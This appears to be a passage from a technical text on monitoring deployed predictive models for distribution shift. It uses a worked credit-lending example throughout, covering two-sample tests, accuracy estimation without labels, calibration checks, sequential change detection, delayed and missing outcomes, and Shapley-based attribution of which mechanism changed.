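The classifier used earlier to compute importance weights, which tells old cases from new ones, can also detect a shift. The analyst trains this domain classifier on half of the data and tests it on the other half. If it does significantly better than guessing, the distributions differ. The lender's classifier would label applicants with a missed bill as new and everyone else as old, which is right for 50% of the new applicants and 70% of the old ones, or 60% overall. On 1,000 held-out applicants, half old and half new, it would get 600 right, more than six standard deviations above the 500 expected from guessing. The cases it most confidently labels as new also give the analyst an idea of what has changed.

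*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to judge whether the classifier beats chance, which is to shuffle the labels 60 to 80 times, as with MMD. That is enough for a single test but too few for a Bonferroni correction across 200 inputs, because it can't produce a p-value much below 0.01. Holding back half of the data also reduces the test's sensitivity somewhat. On a standard physics dataset, the new method in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) consistently outperformed classifier tests and other methods that split the sample, though its designers ran the comparison.

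The lender's model already condenses hundreds of inputs into one forecast, so the lender can run a KS test on the forecasts. As in black-box shift estimation, the forecasts depend only on the inputs, so a change in the distribution of forecasts means that the distribution of inputs has changed too. However, the inputs can change without the test detecting it, since two very different groups of applicants can receive the same forecasts.

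### Experiments on images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles. They changed the test images by adding noise, by rotating and zooming, by making subtle alterations meant to fool a classifier, or by removing some or all of the examples of one class. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected and the number of images available to the detector. These are the shares of shifts that some of the methods detected, averaged over all the simulated changes:

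| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on every pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on the pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The image classifier's outputs worked best overall. The domain classifier needed a lot of data, and the MMD tests used at most 1,000 images because larger samples took too much computation. The researchers were surprised that many separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, despite the heavy correction for multiple testing. Small changes were hard for every method to detect. Even with 10,000 images, the KS tests on the classifier's outputs detected only 54% of them.

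Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. In a collection of photographs of objects, the tests correctly detected a difference between images taken from different angles, but it didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. The tests also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers usually treat as draws from one distribution. One difference is that the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

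The good results for model outputs depend on which shifts the researchers tried. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognise an object's shape and then changed the object's size or position. Tests on the classifier's chosen labels never detected these changes, and tests on its output probabilities detected them only in some cases with large samples. A classifier that needs only the shape tends to discard other information. Principal component analysis, which condenses data without using labels, detected changes in position more often. Wijaya and colleagues' own method, which tests a separate prediction for each of several recognisable properties, detected both kinds of change and showed which property had changed.

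*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested three free software libraries for detecting shift on aerial photographs. A classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% on images like its training data to 84.4% on a collection from another source. The detectors received batches of 16, 32 or 64 of these new images and generally did better with larger batches. The Cramér–von Mises test, which is related to the KS test, detected the shift consistently even in batches of 16, while a test based on Hellinger distance rarely did. However, the detection rate counts only shifted batches, so software that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

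The researchers also tried methods that judge each image separately. These ran within milliseconds, but when set to catch 95% of the new images, they also flagged more than 80% of the familiar ones.

### Very large samples

With enough data, a test will detect a difference too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard built on 100,000 customers, half of them men. If a new sample of the same size is 50.5% male, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, though few lenders would rebuild a model over a change of half a percentage point.

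They propose measuring the size of the change instead. For each group, they divide the change in its share by the standard deviation for a single case, |Pⱼ − qⱼ| / √(qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)), then average the results, weighting each group by its old share. They suggest treating a result above 0.1 as important. The change in the proportion of men scores 0.01, and the rise in missed bills scores 0.44. The 0.1 cut-off is still a rule of thumb, but it doesn't become stricter as the number of customers grows.

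Large datasets also cause more mundane problems. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) gave an artificial label to each row of a 137.5-million-row table from Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company. They changed the labelling rule partway through the table and compared 50 successive blocks with a fixed reference. Three of their five tests raised an alarm on at least 98% of the blocks in which the rule had not changed. They traced the failure of the separate KS tests to a combination of columns that resembled identification numbers and sampling that took the first rows of each block instead of random ones.

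The most reliable test was an approximate version of MMD whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows. When the new rule changed 5% to 10% of all labels, it flagged 80.4% of the affected blocks, with false alarms on 3.2% of the others. The researchers set the alarm threshold using some of the same blocks, so the true false-alarm rate may be higher. The test's average detection rate over all eight scenarios was only 40.2%, because it detected almost nothing in the four where the rule changed fewer than 0.6% of labels. Each block had about 2.75 million rows, so even a large sample doesn't guarantee that a practical monitor will find a small change.

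### When a larger alarm means a smaller error

Larger shifts in the inputs don't reliably do more damage, so measuring their size isn't enough. Three versions of the lender's example show this. The first is the original recession. In the second, job cuts spread just as far, but people miss bills equally often whether or not their employers are cutting jobs. The third is the covariate shift caused by the broker, with missed bills now rising to 60%.

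| | Recession | Job cuts affect only default | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a missed bill | 30% → 50% | 30% → 30% | 30% → 60% |
| PSI | 0.17 | 0 | 0.38 |
| MMD² | 0.08 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy of the best domain classifier | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| Actual default rate | 14.2% → 30.6% | 13.8% → 28.4% | 14.2% → 20.4% |
| Model's average forecast afterwards | 18.3% | 13.8% | 20.4% |

All three measures are highest for the broker, the only case where the model's probabilities are still right. In the second version, where the default rate doubles but the average forecast stays the same, PSI and MMD² are zero and the classifier does no better than guessing. The lender might still want to know about the broker, because the new applicants are riskier, but it has no reason to replace the model.

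In the second version, a better test of the inputs would not help, because the inputs have exactly the same distribution as before. So do the forecasts, which the model computes from the inputs. Any monitor that uses only these data therefore raises an alarm exactly as often as it would if nothing had happened. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it has a 5% chance of detecting the recession, however many new applicants the lender has.

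Pullu and colleagues observed this failure in 20 artificial data streams where the relation between inputs and outcome changed but the inputs' distribution did not. PSI and similar tests, which examine one variable at a time, missed every change in four of the five families of streams. They succeeded in the fifth only because a flaw in the data-generating program altered the outcome column. MMD found the change in all five families, but the researchers had included the true outcomes in the data it tested.

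One suggestion is that a deployed model's own output could replace the outcome. This would not help the lender, whose inputs have not changed. A fixed model gives the same forecast for the same inputs, so its forecasts add no information about who defaults.

In the original recession, the inputs show that something has changed but not whether the model is still right, since the broker could cause the same rise in missed bills. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose an analyst knows the full joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the old population, but only the distribution of inputs in the new one. Without restrictions on the model, the analyst can work out its new accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(Y|X) in the new population. Estimating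 a model's accuracy is then as hard as finding the best new model.

No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift. A method that is correct under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

The lender can do better by monitoring records that its model doesn't use. In the second version, the share of applicants whose employer is listed in the public register of planned redundancies would still rise from 26% to 58%, a PSI of 0.44. But the lender would have to know in advance that job cuts matter and that the register tracks them, which is the kind of assumption Garg and colleagues' result requires.

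### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

If an analyst is willing to make assumptions, the model's stated confidence can provide an estimate of its accuracy. The confidence is the probability that the model gives to its preferred answer. The simplest method averages it over the new cases, which is right if the model is still calibrated. Garg and colleagues propose a different method, average thresholded confidence (ATC):

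1. Run the model on old cases that it wasn't trained on, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, the threshold is the confidence that 90% of cases exceed.
3. Run the model on the new cases. The share above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.

The lender's model gives every applicant a risk below 50%, so as a yes-or-no classifier it always predicts repayment, which is correct for 85.8% of the old file. Its confidence is 92% for applicants without a missed bill and 71.3% for the others. To apply ATC to a model with only two confidence levels, we have to split tied cases at random. All of the first group and 52.7% of the second then fall above the threshold.

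| | Average confidence | ATC estimate | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 81.7% | 76.3% | 69.4% |
| Job cuts affect only default | 86.2% | 86.2% | 71.6% |
| Broker | 79.6% | 71.6% | 79.6% |

In the recession, ATC estimates accuracy more closely than average confidence does, but only because it gives lower estimates for any group with more missed bills. For the same reason, it wrongly indicates a large loss of accuracy in the broker's case. Neither method detects the second version of the recession.

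On real images and text, ATC did much better than this example might suggest. Garg and colleagues compared it with average confidence and with a method that uses the rate at which two separately trained models agree. These are the average errors, in percentage points of accuracy, after the researchers had recalibrated the models on old data:

| New data | Average confidence | Agreement of two models | ATC |
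|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Newly collected small images (CIFAR-10) | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals: new kinds within known classes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects: new kinds within known classes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The last two rows resemble the lender's problem when employers close, because the new data contain groups absent from the training data. ATC was still the best of the three methods there, but its errors of 11 and 18 points are too large for most decisions about whether to keep using a model.

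Garg and colleagues also explain why ATC succeeds in a simple artificial case. One input completely determines the correct answer, and a second is only correlated with that answer. If only the correlation changes, ATC's estimate approaches the true accuracy as the amount of data grows. If the first input's range narrows, ATC can overestimate accuracy. Neither change alters the correct answer for a given pair of inputs, so neither is a concept shift.

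In ordinary image tasks, P(Y|X) also barely changes. A dog photographed with a different camera is still a dog, although a classifier may fail to recognise it. But in lending, a borrower with a missed bill can become more likely to default without any change in the record. Good results on images are therefore weak evidence that ATC would work for a lender in a recession.

### Errors in language models

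A language model's confidence can be misleading on unfamiliar questions, so some researchers look at its internal calculations instead. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used tasks for which earlier work had found where a model represents the steps of its solution. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. To answer correctly, the model has to compare the price with both amounts, and researchers can locate the parts of its internal state that carry the results of these comparisons.

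Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies these internal values from a new question into the model while it processes questions it is known to have answered correctly. If the copied values consistently produce the model's answer to the new question, that answer probably came from the usual solution, and the method rates it as more likely to be right. If the results vary with the surrounding text, the model may have reached its answer another way. A second method, value probing, measures how clearly the internal values fall into one category or another.

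Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, changing details such as the currency symbol or the language of people's names. They scored each method by AUC, here the probability that it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. On familiar questions, the internal features did about as well as the model's confidence or slightly better. On altered questions, counterfactual simulation raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Counterfactual simulation doesn't need correct answers to the new questions, but it does need a set of familiar questions with known answers. It also needs a reasonable account of how the model solves the task, which nobody has for many uses of language models.

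The method also assumes that the same facts in a question always lead to the same correct answer. For example, a model might reliably retrieve the name of a country's president. After a new president is elected, the model's internal values and answer would stay the same, so the method would still rate the old name as likely to be correct.

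## Detecting a shift from outcomes

Once its new loans mature, the lender can compare the model's forecasts with which borrowers defaulted. After job cuts spread, the average forecast was 18.3% but the default rate was 30.6%, a gap the lender could not have found from the borrowers' inputs alone.

With only a few outcomes, chance might explain the gap. If the forecasts are right, a borrower with forecast p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of defaults, so the standard error of the default rate among n borrowers is

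√(Σ p(1 − p)) / n.

Half of the new borrowers have a forecast of 28.7% and the other half 8.0%, so the standard error of the default rate is 5.3 percentage points for 50 loans and 1.7 for 500. The gap of 12.3 points is about 2.3 standard errors with 50 outcomes and 7.4 with 500. If the model is correct, a gap of 2.3 standard errors occurs about one time in fifty, and a gap of 7.4 practically never occurs. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. The true standard error is larger if a single event, such as a factory closure, can make many of them default together.

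### Calibration and error

*Perioperative risk scores*, a medical review, uses the term calibration-in-the-large for comparing the average forecast with the overall event rate. Errors in different groups can cancel, so the review also describes the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the forecast. A slope of 1 means the forecasts are spread out correctly, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The table applies both checks to changes described earlier and to a recovery in which all job cuts end.

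| What happened | Average forecast | Default rate | Calibration slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14.2% | 14.2% | 1 | 0.113 |
| Job cuts spread to 60% of borrowers | 18.3% | 30.6% | 0.84 | 0.211 |
| Broker sends more people with missed bills | 18.3% | 18.3% | 1 | 0.139 |
| Payment holiday during job cuts | 12.5% | 13.4% | 0.48 | 0.117 |
| All job cuts end | 12.1% | 6.0% | 0.49 | 0.064 |

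After the payment holiday, the lender would need about 5,600 outcomes before the overall gap reached two standard errors. If it checked borrowers without a missed bill separately, it would need about 270 outcomes from that group.

The error can also fall after a shift. When job cuts end, the model predicts twice the actual average risk, but its error falls because default has become rarer and so easier to predict. A monitor that checks only for rising error would miss this shift. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes a real case in which the logistic EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, quickly became outdated as patients' outcomes improved.

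Analysts often check calibration on a moving window of recent cases. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for hospital patients with Covid-19. Each model was checked on the latest 2,000 patients, with the window moving forward 500 patients at a time, and was updated whenever miscalibration passed a threshold. The updated models always did better than the originals. A shorter window would detect a shift sooner but give noisier estimates of calibration.

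### Breaks in a regression

Economists have long had tests for whether a regression's coefficients changed at some date. Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, suits a date that the analyst can name in advance. The analyst fits one regression to all the data, then separate regressions to the data before and after the date. Separate regressions always fit at least as well as a single one, so the test measures whether they fit better than chance would explain:

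F = [(S_all − S_before − S_after) / k] / [(S_before + S_after) / (n − 2k)],

where each S is a sum of squared residuals, k is the number of coefficients and n is the number of cases. Suppose the lender regresses default on missed bills, using 500 loans from before the recession and 500 from after it. There are two coefficients, S_all is 157.60, S_before is 56.43 and S_after is 97.73. F is then 11.1, well above 3.0, the value that chance exceeds 5% of the time. The result is approximate because the test assumes equally noisy outcomes in both periods.

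A lender that didn't know the date of the break could calculate F for every possible date and take the largest value, but the largest of many values is more likely to be high by chance than a single value would be. With two coefficients and dates from the middle 70% of the file, the 5% threshold therefore rises to about 5.9. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several unknown breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimise the total squared residuals. It adds another break only if the fit improves by more than a threshold that accounts for the search over dates. This can reveal a recession followed by a recovery, which a single comparison of early and late loans might miss.

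### CUSUM

Chow's test and the Bai–Perron method are for data that has already been collected. If a lender repeats an ordinary 5% test as loans come in, each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced checks, and a false alarm is certain eventually if the checks continue forever.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, accumulates evidence case by case. In one version, the lender chooses the default rates it wants to detect, here 43.6% and 17.6%, and each loan adds

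ln(probability of the outcome at those rates / probability according to the model).

A default adds 0.42 to the total if the borrower had missed a bill and 0.79 if not. A repayment subtracts 0.23 if the borrower had missed a bill and 0.11 if not. Whenever the total falls below zero, the lender resets it to zero, so that a long run of repayments can't offset later defaults.

Suppose the lender raises an alarm when the total reaches 6.9. While the model is right, the total tends to fall, and the average time to a false alarm is at least e^6.9, or about 1,000 loans. In the recession the total climbs by 0.049 per loan on average, so the alarm comes after about 140 loans. With a threshold of 9.2, false alarms would come at most once in 10,000 loans on average, but the alarm in the recession would come after about 190 loans, roughly 50 later than with the lower threshold.

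The delay also depends on how well the lender guessed the new default rates. If the rates had risen only half as far as the lender guessed, the total would hardly climb on average, and the alarm would typically come only after several hundred loans.

### DDM and ADWIN

Most detectors for streams of data use only the sequence of right and wrong predictions, according to *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021). The lender's model predicts repayment for everyone, so its error rate is the default rate. The drift detection method, or DDM, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, works as follows:

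1. After each outcome, calculate the error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s.
2. Keep the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest.
3. When p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start saving cases.
4. When p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, declare a drift and train a new model on the saved cases.

After 10,000 normal loans, the lender's DDM would need about 450 loans from the recession to declare a drift. It is slow because p is an average over the whole history.

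Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, published by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà in 2007, discards old history. It keeps a window of n recent results and tries cutting it into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the two error rates differ by more than

√[½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)],

it drops the older part. The constant δ controls false alarms. With δ = 0.002, about 320 recession loans would be enough.

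Both detectors could also raise an alarm in the broker's case, where the default rate rises but the probabilities are still right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) discusses a related fault in detectors based on the error rate. If a model is wrong more often on one outcome than the other, its error rate changes whenever the outcomes' frequencies do. Prati and de Faria instead monitor recall (the share of defaulters the model flags) and specificity (the share of people who repay that it doesn't flag), which stay constant under label shift. In their experiments, a detector based on these measures raised no excess false alarms under label shift, while detectors based on the error rate did.

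However, recall and specificity don't solve the broker problem. If the lender flags everyone with a missed bill, the broker's applicants raise recall from 60.6% to 78.2%, even though P(Y|X) hasn't changed. Comparing forecasts with outcomes within each group would correctly show no gap.

When an outcome is rare, some windows contain no cases of it, and recall for those windows is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If 1% of cases have the outcome, about 37% of windows of 100 cases contain none. Some software records the undefined recall as zero, which can set off a false alarm. Prati and de Faria recommend reporting no value instead.

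### Tests that allow constant checking

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur but will eventually raise one, whereas a test martingale limits the chance of ever raising one. The lender starts with an imaginary £1 and, after each loan, multiplies its money by the probability of the outcome at the rates it wants to detect, divided by the probability according to the model. If the model is right, this is a fair game, so the expected amount is £1 at every stage. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is then at most 5%. If the lender raises an alarm only at £20, it can check after every loan and stop whenever it likes, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

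If the recession begins when the test does, the money reaches £20 after about 60 loans. If 100 normal loans come first, the money typically falls to about 2p, and the alarm then takes roughly 145 recession loans. CUSUM's resets prevent that loss, but CUSUM doesn't have the stronger guarantee.

The lender's money is an e-value, which measures evidence against a hypothesis and has an expected value of at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, built calibration tests from e-values. In simulations, these detected miscalibration about as well as existing tests that don't allow repeated checking. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses the same approach to monitor inflation forecasts, and notes that a steady rise in the e-value can show when a problem began, even before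 the e-value reaches the alarm threshold. The paper treats the test as valid at any time for forecasts one period ahead, but forecasts for longer periods overlap. A lender's twelve-month loans also overlap, so a single bad month can affect many outcomes.

Confidence sequences provide the same protection for estimates. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new case, which all contain the true value with a stated probability. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated up to 1,000 yes-or-no results with a true rate of 60% and calculated a lower bound that should exceed the true rate at most 10% of the time. The chance that the bound had been too high at some point quickly passed 10% when they recalculated an ordinary bound as data arrived, but not when they used a bound from a confidence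 sequence.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence sequences to build a monitor that ignores shifts too small to matter. Its user chooses a measure of error and a tolerated increase, ε:

1. Use held-back old cases to calculate an upper bound, U, on the model's original error.
2. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound, L, on the average error since monitoring began, using a confidence sequence.
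3. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U + ε.

Suppose the probability that U is too low is at most δ_S, and the probability that L is ever too high is at most δ_T. Then the probability that a harmless shift ever causes an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This bound requires independent cases and a measure of error with known limits, but the distribution can change in any way, including gradually. With a tolerance of 0.05 in mean squared error, the lender's recession counts as harmful because it raises the error by 0.098, while the broker's applicants count as harmless because they raise it by only 0.026.

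In one experiment, researchers trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and set an alarm for a 10% increase in the error rate. They then showed the network images that had been blurred, had a zigzag drawn over them, or had the digit moved. Only moving the digit was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. In another experiment, a network listed several possible labels for each photograph, and only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused the lists to omit the right label too often.

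The definition of harm doesn't always match what the lender needs. If the broker sent only people with missed bills, the error would rise by 0.092 and could set off an alarm, even though a new model with the same input could do no better.

Averaging the error since monitoring began also makes the monitor slow to notice late changes. After 10,000 normal loans, the lender would need more than 10,000 recession loans before the average error rose by 0.05. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one solution, which is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. False alarms then come at least 1/δ cases apart on average, so the lender would need a δ of 0.001 to match CUSUM's 1,000 loans. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead calculates intervals forwards from the first case and backwards from the latest one, and signals a change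 when they don't overlap. This method detects larger rises in error sooner.

### Combining a few outcomes with many unlabelled cases

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend this monitor to settings where outcomes are scarce but inputs are plentiful. A second model guesses the missing outcomes, and the known outcomes correct for its mistakes. The estimated error in each period is

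η × (average guessed error on unlabelled cases) + average of (true error − η × guessed error) on labelled cases,

where η determines how much the estimate relies on the guesses. Suppose η is 1 and the guesses imply an error of 0.15 on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases they imply 0.16, but the true error is 0.22. The guesses are therefore 0.06 too low on average, and the corrected estimate is 0.21.

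The estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, provided that η depends only on earlier data and that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. Good guesses reduce the estimate's variance, so the lower bound on the error can cross the alarm threshold sooner. The limit on false alarms is still δ_S + δ_T, without any assumption about the second model.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. When the researchers gradually added noise to photographs, the average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version that uses only labelled cases raised one at about step 800. A method that used no outcomes from the new data raised no alarm in the period studied. In a test on a language model, harder questions began at step 200 and the average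 error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The same two methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively.

The delays were thus 20% and 12% shorter than with labelled cases alone, which is useful but modest. Better guesses led to earlier alarms. The average alarm came at step 450 when GPT-4.1 guessed the answers to the questions, compared with step 509 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The main experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Many organisations would find that too high, and a lower limit would lengthen the delays.

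Zhang and colleagues also derive an approximate delay for the version that uses only labelled cases, if the shift is present from the start:

ln(1/δ_T) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Here Δ is the amount by which the true error exceeds the alarm threshold, v is the variance of the error estimate at each step, and λ is a tuning constant between 0 and 1. For the lender in the recession, with 10,000 held-back old loans and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the delay is about 600 loans at a tolerance of 0.05 and about 210 at a tolerance of 0.02.

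Prediction-powered monitoring can also be slower than using labelled cases alone, because including guesses widens the range of possible estimates, which loosens the bound. The lender would probably have this problem. A missed bill is weak evidence of whether a particular person will default, so guessing outcomes from missed bills would reduce the variance by at most 4%, and the wider range would more than cancel out this benefit.

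### Outcomes that arrive late

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that a monitor based on outcomes can miss a shift when the outcomes arrive late. In a simulation of a mental-health classifier over 20 time steps, the share of flagged cases that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, while monitors of the inputs gave no reliable signal. A detector based on outcomes never raised an alarm within the simulation when the outcomes arrived a month or a year late.

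The lender shouldn't count only the loans whose outcome it knows. A default may be clear after a few months, but a twelve-month loan counts as repaid only at the end, so nearly all the early outcomes are defaults. Prati and de Faria point out that the early labels over-represent whichever outcome people can confirm first.

The lender's best remedy is to compare loans of the same age. Suppose half of all defaults in the old file happened within six months. The forecasts for the new loans then imply that 9.2% should default within six months, but in the recession 15.3% do. With 500 loans, the gap is 4.8 standard errors. This is weaker evidence than the 7.4 standard errors available after a year, but it arrives six months earlier. If job cuts made people default sooner but not more often, the comparison would exaggerate the problem, but it would still correctly show that something had changed.

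Prati and de Faria offer a more general method. Until a case's outcome arrives, they count the case fractionally, using the model's recalibrated probabilities. A loan with a 28.7% forecast of default counts as 0.287 of a default and 0.713 of a repayment. They replace these fractions with the actual outcome when it arrives. In some of their tests on real data, this method recovered the true recall but only partly corrected other measures.

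Fractional counting is poorly suited to detecting concept shift because its fractions come from outcomes that have already arrived. During a recession, it would keep adding the old default rates to the total. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes a similar criticism of accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence. Fractional counting can make an average more complete, but an alarm should depend on observed outcomes.

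### Outcomes missing for rejected applicants

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a credit model only on accepted applicants overstates its performance, because the test leaves out those the model rated riskiest.

Calibration among accepted applicants can still be informative. If the lender decides using only recorded inputs, accepted and rejected people with the same inputs have the same risk. But staff sometimes overrule the model because of something it doesn't include, such as a court judgment for debt. A change in how often they do so can look like a change in risk, as with the telephone calls to employers described earlier. Also, if the lender rejects everyone with a missed bill, it has no outcomes with which to check whether the forecast for that group is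 still right.

The most reliable remedy is to lend to a few rejected applicants chosen at random. Suppose the lender rejects 5,000 people with missed bills, then lends to a random 100 of them. If 44 default and the model forecast about 29, the gap is 3.4 standard errors. The lender counts each of these loans 50 times when estimating the default rate for all applicants, because each represents 50 rejected people. If a repayment gains £100 and a default loses £300, as before, the 100 loans would lose about £1,500 in normal times and £7,400 in the recession. A lender can compare these losses with the cost of using a wrong model on thousands of applicants.

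Kozodoi and colleagues had rare data of this kind, from a micro-lender that had approved some loans at random. They used it to judge methods for guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants. Adding these guesses to the training data improved the models only modestly. Allowing for uncertainty about the rejected applicants when evaluating a model was more useful, and using that evaluation to set the acceptance rate raised profit by about 8%. But their evaluation method relies on prior knowledge of how often rejected applicants default. If that knowledge dates from before a recession, the method can't reveal the change.

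### Outcomes that the model's advice changes

When doctors act on a warning, they may prevent the event it predicted. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating without extra treatment. Doctors treat all of them, which halves the risk, and 20 deteriorate. The model's forecasts now look twice as high as they should have been, and 80 of its 100 warnings look false. Retraining it on these outcomes would lower the forecasts for patients who still need treatment, the same error that the pneumonia models had for patients with asthma.

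*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) mentions a sepsis warning system called TREWS as a real example. Doctors ordered antibiotics sooner when they used it, and a study found that it reduced deaths and organ failure. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same problem with predictions of hospital readmission, where high-risk patients get more follow-up care. It argues that analysts must define what they are monitoring in causal terms, for example as the risk a patient would have without the extra care.

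One option is to monitor only patients who didn't get the extra treatment. These patients are mostly low-risk, so their overall error rate or AUC would be misleading. Feng and colleagues show that comparing their forecasts with their outcomes can still work under either of two conditions. The simpler one is that, among patients with the same forecast, doctors' choices are unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The other is that the bias from doctors' choices stays constant. For instance, if doctors treat the sickest patients at each forecast level, untreated patients with a 40% forecast might deteriorate only 30% of the time. As long as doctors' choices keep lowering the rate by ten points, a rise from 30% to 45% among untreated patients means the risk without treatment has risen by 15 points for everyone with that forecast.

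The monitor is a CUSUM, which adds up the differences between outcomes and forecasts from each possible starting date and finds the date with the largest total. Software sets the alarm limits by simulating many sequences of outcomes for the same patients, assuming no change, and choosing limits so that only a permitted share of the sequences cross them.

Feng and colleagues tested the procedure on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using past records of 2,434 patients at one hospital. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and simulated monitoring from December 2019. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, and the change appeared from its chart to have begun in May. The pandemic had altered the mix of patients, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The test shows that the procedure can run on hospital data, but it is weak evidence that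 the procedure is accurate, because the researchers allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and had to assume that one of the two conditions held.

The more doctors trust a model, the fewer high-risk patients go untreated. In simulations where doctors treated nearly everyone with a forecast above 50%, alarms came much later when the change mainly affected high-risk patients. Feng and colleagues suggest randomly withholding the model's advice on some patients from their doctors, where that is ethical, so that the doctors treat those patients as they would without it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether predictions are changing outcomes, and recommends repeating it regularly because people may respond differently to the same forecasts over time.

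## Finding out which part of the process changed

When the lender's new loans mature, it finds that the default rate has risen from 14.2% to 30.6%. An alarm based on this rise does not identify its cause, but the right response depends on the cause. The lender should repair a broken data feed, for example, but refit its model if borrowers with the same records have become riskier.

The first step is to ask whether a variable changed because its causes did or because the mechanism that sets it did. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a service whose users' activity and age distribution change at the same time. If people of each age are as active as before, the change in activity comes from the change in ages. Otherwise, the mechanism that sets activity has changed.

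### Replacing one mechanism at a time

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) turned this reasoning into a calculation. The analyst draws a causal graph, splits the joint distribution into one mechanism per variable, and estimates each mechanism separately from the old and new data. The analyst then replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and records how much the result changes at each step.

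Suppose the lender's graph contains only a missed bill and default, X → Y. The two mechanisms are P(X) and P(Y|X), which give four combinations:

| Share with a missed bill, P(X) | Default rates by group, P(Y\|X) | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 14.2% |
| New | Old | 18.3% |
| Old | New | 25.4% |
| New | New | 30.6% |

If the lender replaces P(X) first, that step adds 4.1 points and replacing P(Y|X) adds the other 12.3. If the lender replaces P(Y|X) first, that step adds 11.2 points and replacing P(X) adds 5.2. Neither order is more correct, so the method averages the two results and attributes 4.7 points to P(X) and 11.7 to P(Y|X).

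This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. With n mechanisms, the charge to mechanism j is

φⱼ = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)],

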